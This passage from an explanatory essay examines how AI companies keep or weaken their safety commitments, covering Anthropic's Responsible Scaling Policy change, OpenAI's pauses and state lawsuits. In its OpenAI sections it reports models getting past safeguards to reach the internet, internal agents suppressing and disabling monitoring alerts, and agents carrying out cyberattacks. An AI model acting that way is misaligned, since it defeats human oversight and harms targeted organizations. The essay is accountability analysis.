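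AI developers sometimes responded badly to outsiders who reported problems, too. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of information security wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training a model, and not to deploy it, if the company couldn't guarantee that its safeguards met its own standards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise.

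Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. He did not think it made sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation.

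Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

Karnofsky's argument is more interesting because it applies to any strict rule. If a finding has severe consequences, the people who decide whether to make it will look for ways to avoid it. The safety principle at General Motors gave engineers a similar reason to call a stalling car an inconvenience rather than a safety problem. Softening the consequences is one remedy, but Anthropic could also have given the decision to someone with no stake in the release, much as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution audits.

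Kaplan's argument depends on whether competitors would train equally dangerous models anyway. If they would, a pause by Anthropic alone might achieve little. OpenAI's framework handles this problem with a narrower exception. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after confirming that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic could have adopted similar conditions for a pause instead of dropping the pledge.

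Futurism called Anthropic's reasoning a "spurious justification" and asked why competitors' behavior should stop the company from leading by example. It also noted that on the day of the announcement, the American defense secretary threatened to cut Anthropic off from military work unless it loosened its limits on how the military could use Claude. Those limits are separate from the pledge to pause, and Futurism offers no evidence of a connection. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn.

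Two other critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls. They argued that investors who pay for enormous training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, so it did not break the policy. This was more open than keeping a rule on paper and ignoring it. But the pledge was useful only if it held when keeping it became hard, so withdrawing it before then left anyone who had relied on it little better off than if Anthropic had broken it.

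### When developers held back

A framework caused a cautious decision only if the company would have acted differently without it. The table lists other possible explanations for four such decisions.

| Decision | What the framework required | Recent incident | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds stricter safeguards, May 2025 | Stricter safeguards above a threshold for weapons risks | None comparable | Little |
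| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, August 2026 | A halt at the Critical level | The Hugging Face attack | A letter from 15 state attorneys general |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models, September 2026 | A halt at the Critical level, which Astra had reached | A model got past new safeguards and onto the internet | A California investigation |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Adequate safeguards before release | The same failure | The same investigation |

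Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best evidence that a framework can change conduct. The company added stronger protection against theft of the model and against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the framework's threshold for these protections, but it could no longer rule that out. No scandal had forced it to act. The step also required little commercial sacrifice, because the model came out on schedule and few customers ask about such weapons. The release shows that a framework can lead a company to add safeguards to a model, which is easier than getting it to stop a release.

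OpenAI's governance also appears to have delayed releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in a lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, usually a critic of OpenAI, found this encouraging. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or for how long, so they can't tell whether it stopped something dangerous or only asked for a little more testing.

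In August 2026, OpenAI's framework, the Hugging Face attack and outside pressure all gave the company reason to slow down. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on July 21, and the attorneys general wrote on August 3. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, though smaller work continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

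OpenAI said the framework had guided it through earlier changes in its models' abilities. The framework did supply the category and the idea of a halt, but one of the new safeguards suggests that the attack mattered more. It was only after the attack that OpenAI began monitoring Astra's reasoning for signs of misalignment wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training and evaluation, with security staff able to interrupt risky activity. The framework had listed effective oversight as a safeguard against misaligned models since April 2025, and employees had warned about weak monitoring during tests months before the attack.

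OpenAI also began to disclose more. On September 16 it published six reports of unauthorized or unexpected behavior by its models and promised to release more, even for incidents that cause no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News. SB 53 sets a higher threshold for disclosure. The company added that it did not believe the industry could keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The reports did not indicate how often such behavior occurs, so readers could not tell whether the problem was getting worse.

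Later that month, OpenAI revealed that a model had broken through the company's new safeguards and reached the internet. A review by the company found earlier cases of unauthorized access that nobody had noticed, and the company paused training of its most advanced models. It then announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns, as DT Next's reprint reports.

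This time the researchers' concerns stopped a release. The executives may have taken them more seriously because of the attack, or because ignoring another written warning during an investigation would have been legally dangerous. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the attack also led to the investigation. The framework changed little between the spring, when executives set the warnings aside, and September, when they acted, so it can't explain much of the difference.

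OpenAI's November agreement with METR covers its largest run of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the large-scale training paused in September had restarted or soon would. The monitoring problems had persisted. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### When the written standard permits the harm

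The cases above concern whether companies followed protective rules, but a rule can also be harmful in itself. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

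Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passage after Reuters asked about it, and said such examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the approvals, though reviewers can miss a passage in a document that long.

The document was a content standard rather than a safety framework, but it shows that measuring compliance can't reveal whether the rules themselves are acceptable. An employee or auditor who checked the chatbot's answers against the standard would have found no violations in conversations that most parents would consider appalling. The standard was changed only because a reporter judged the rules themselves.

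### What happens across many companies

These disputes, like the earlier corporate cases, can't show how often companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines 16 companies that made eight commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft.

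The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company through the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

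A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because the researchers counted only what companies had published, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some of the 16 companies also largely do not develop their own models, so the commitment fit them poorly. The scores therefore measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. OpenAI had the best score for published evidence, but later, in 2026, it failed to notice that its own agents were attacking someone else.

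Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody can tell from these disclosures whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. A company that tested its models before 2023 would get full marks for continuing to do so.

Commitments can also weaken over time. In July 2026 a third-party review found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Stelling and colleagues also found weakened commitments, and Anthropic rewrote its policy, although it did so publicly. A study that scores each company against its current promises will not detect this weakening, because a company can raise its score by promising less.

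### State attorneys general step in

By late summer, outsiders had also begun judging developers' conduct. In their August letter, released by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack and of any earlier concerns about testing. They also demanded that it protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity, and asked it to stop prompting models to attempt advanced cyberattacks in internal tests until it could show that it could run them safely.

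If a developer stops testing a model's ability to attack, it also stops learning about that ability, and the danger becomes harder for everyone to see. The request to stop testing makes more sense as a temporary measure while the company repairs its testing environment, which is how it is framed in the letter.

California went further, opening a formal investigation in September and serving OpenAI with a subpoena late that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on November 16, and the office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

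The state describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organizations and cooperated with the attorney general. If OpenAI did withhold records, its new openness about incidents was less complete than it appeared in September.

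Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

The suit relies on older laws, so a court could decide it without ruling on whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards or whether Astra's system card should have listed a risk tier. The employees' emails about monitoring may matter more to the case than either framework, because they could help establish what OpenAI's executives knew before the attack.
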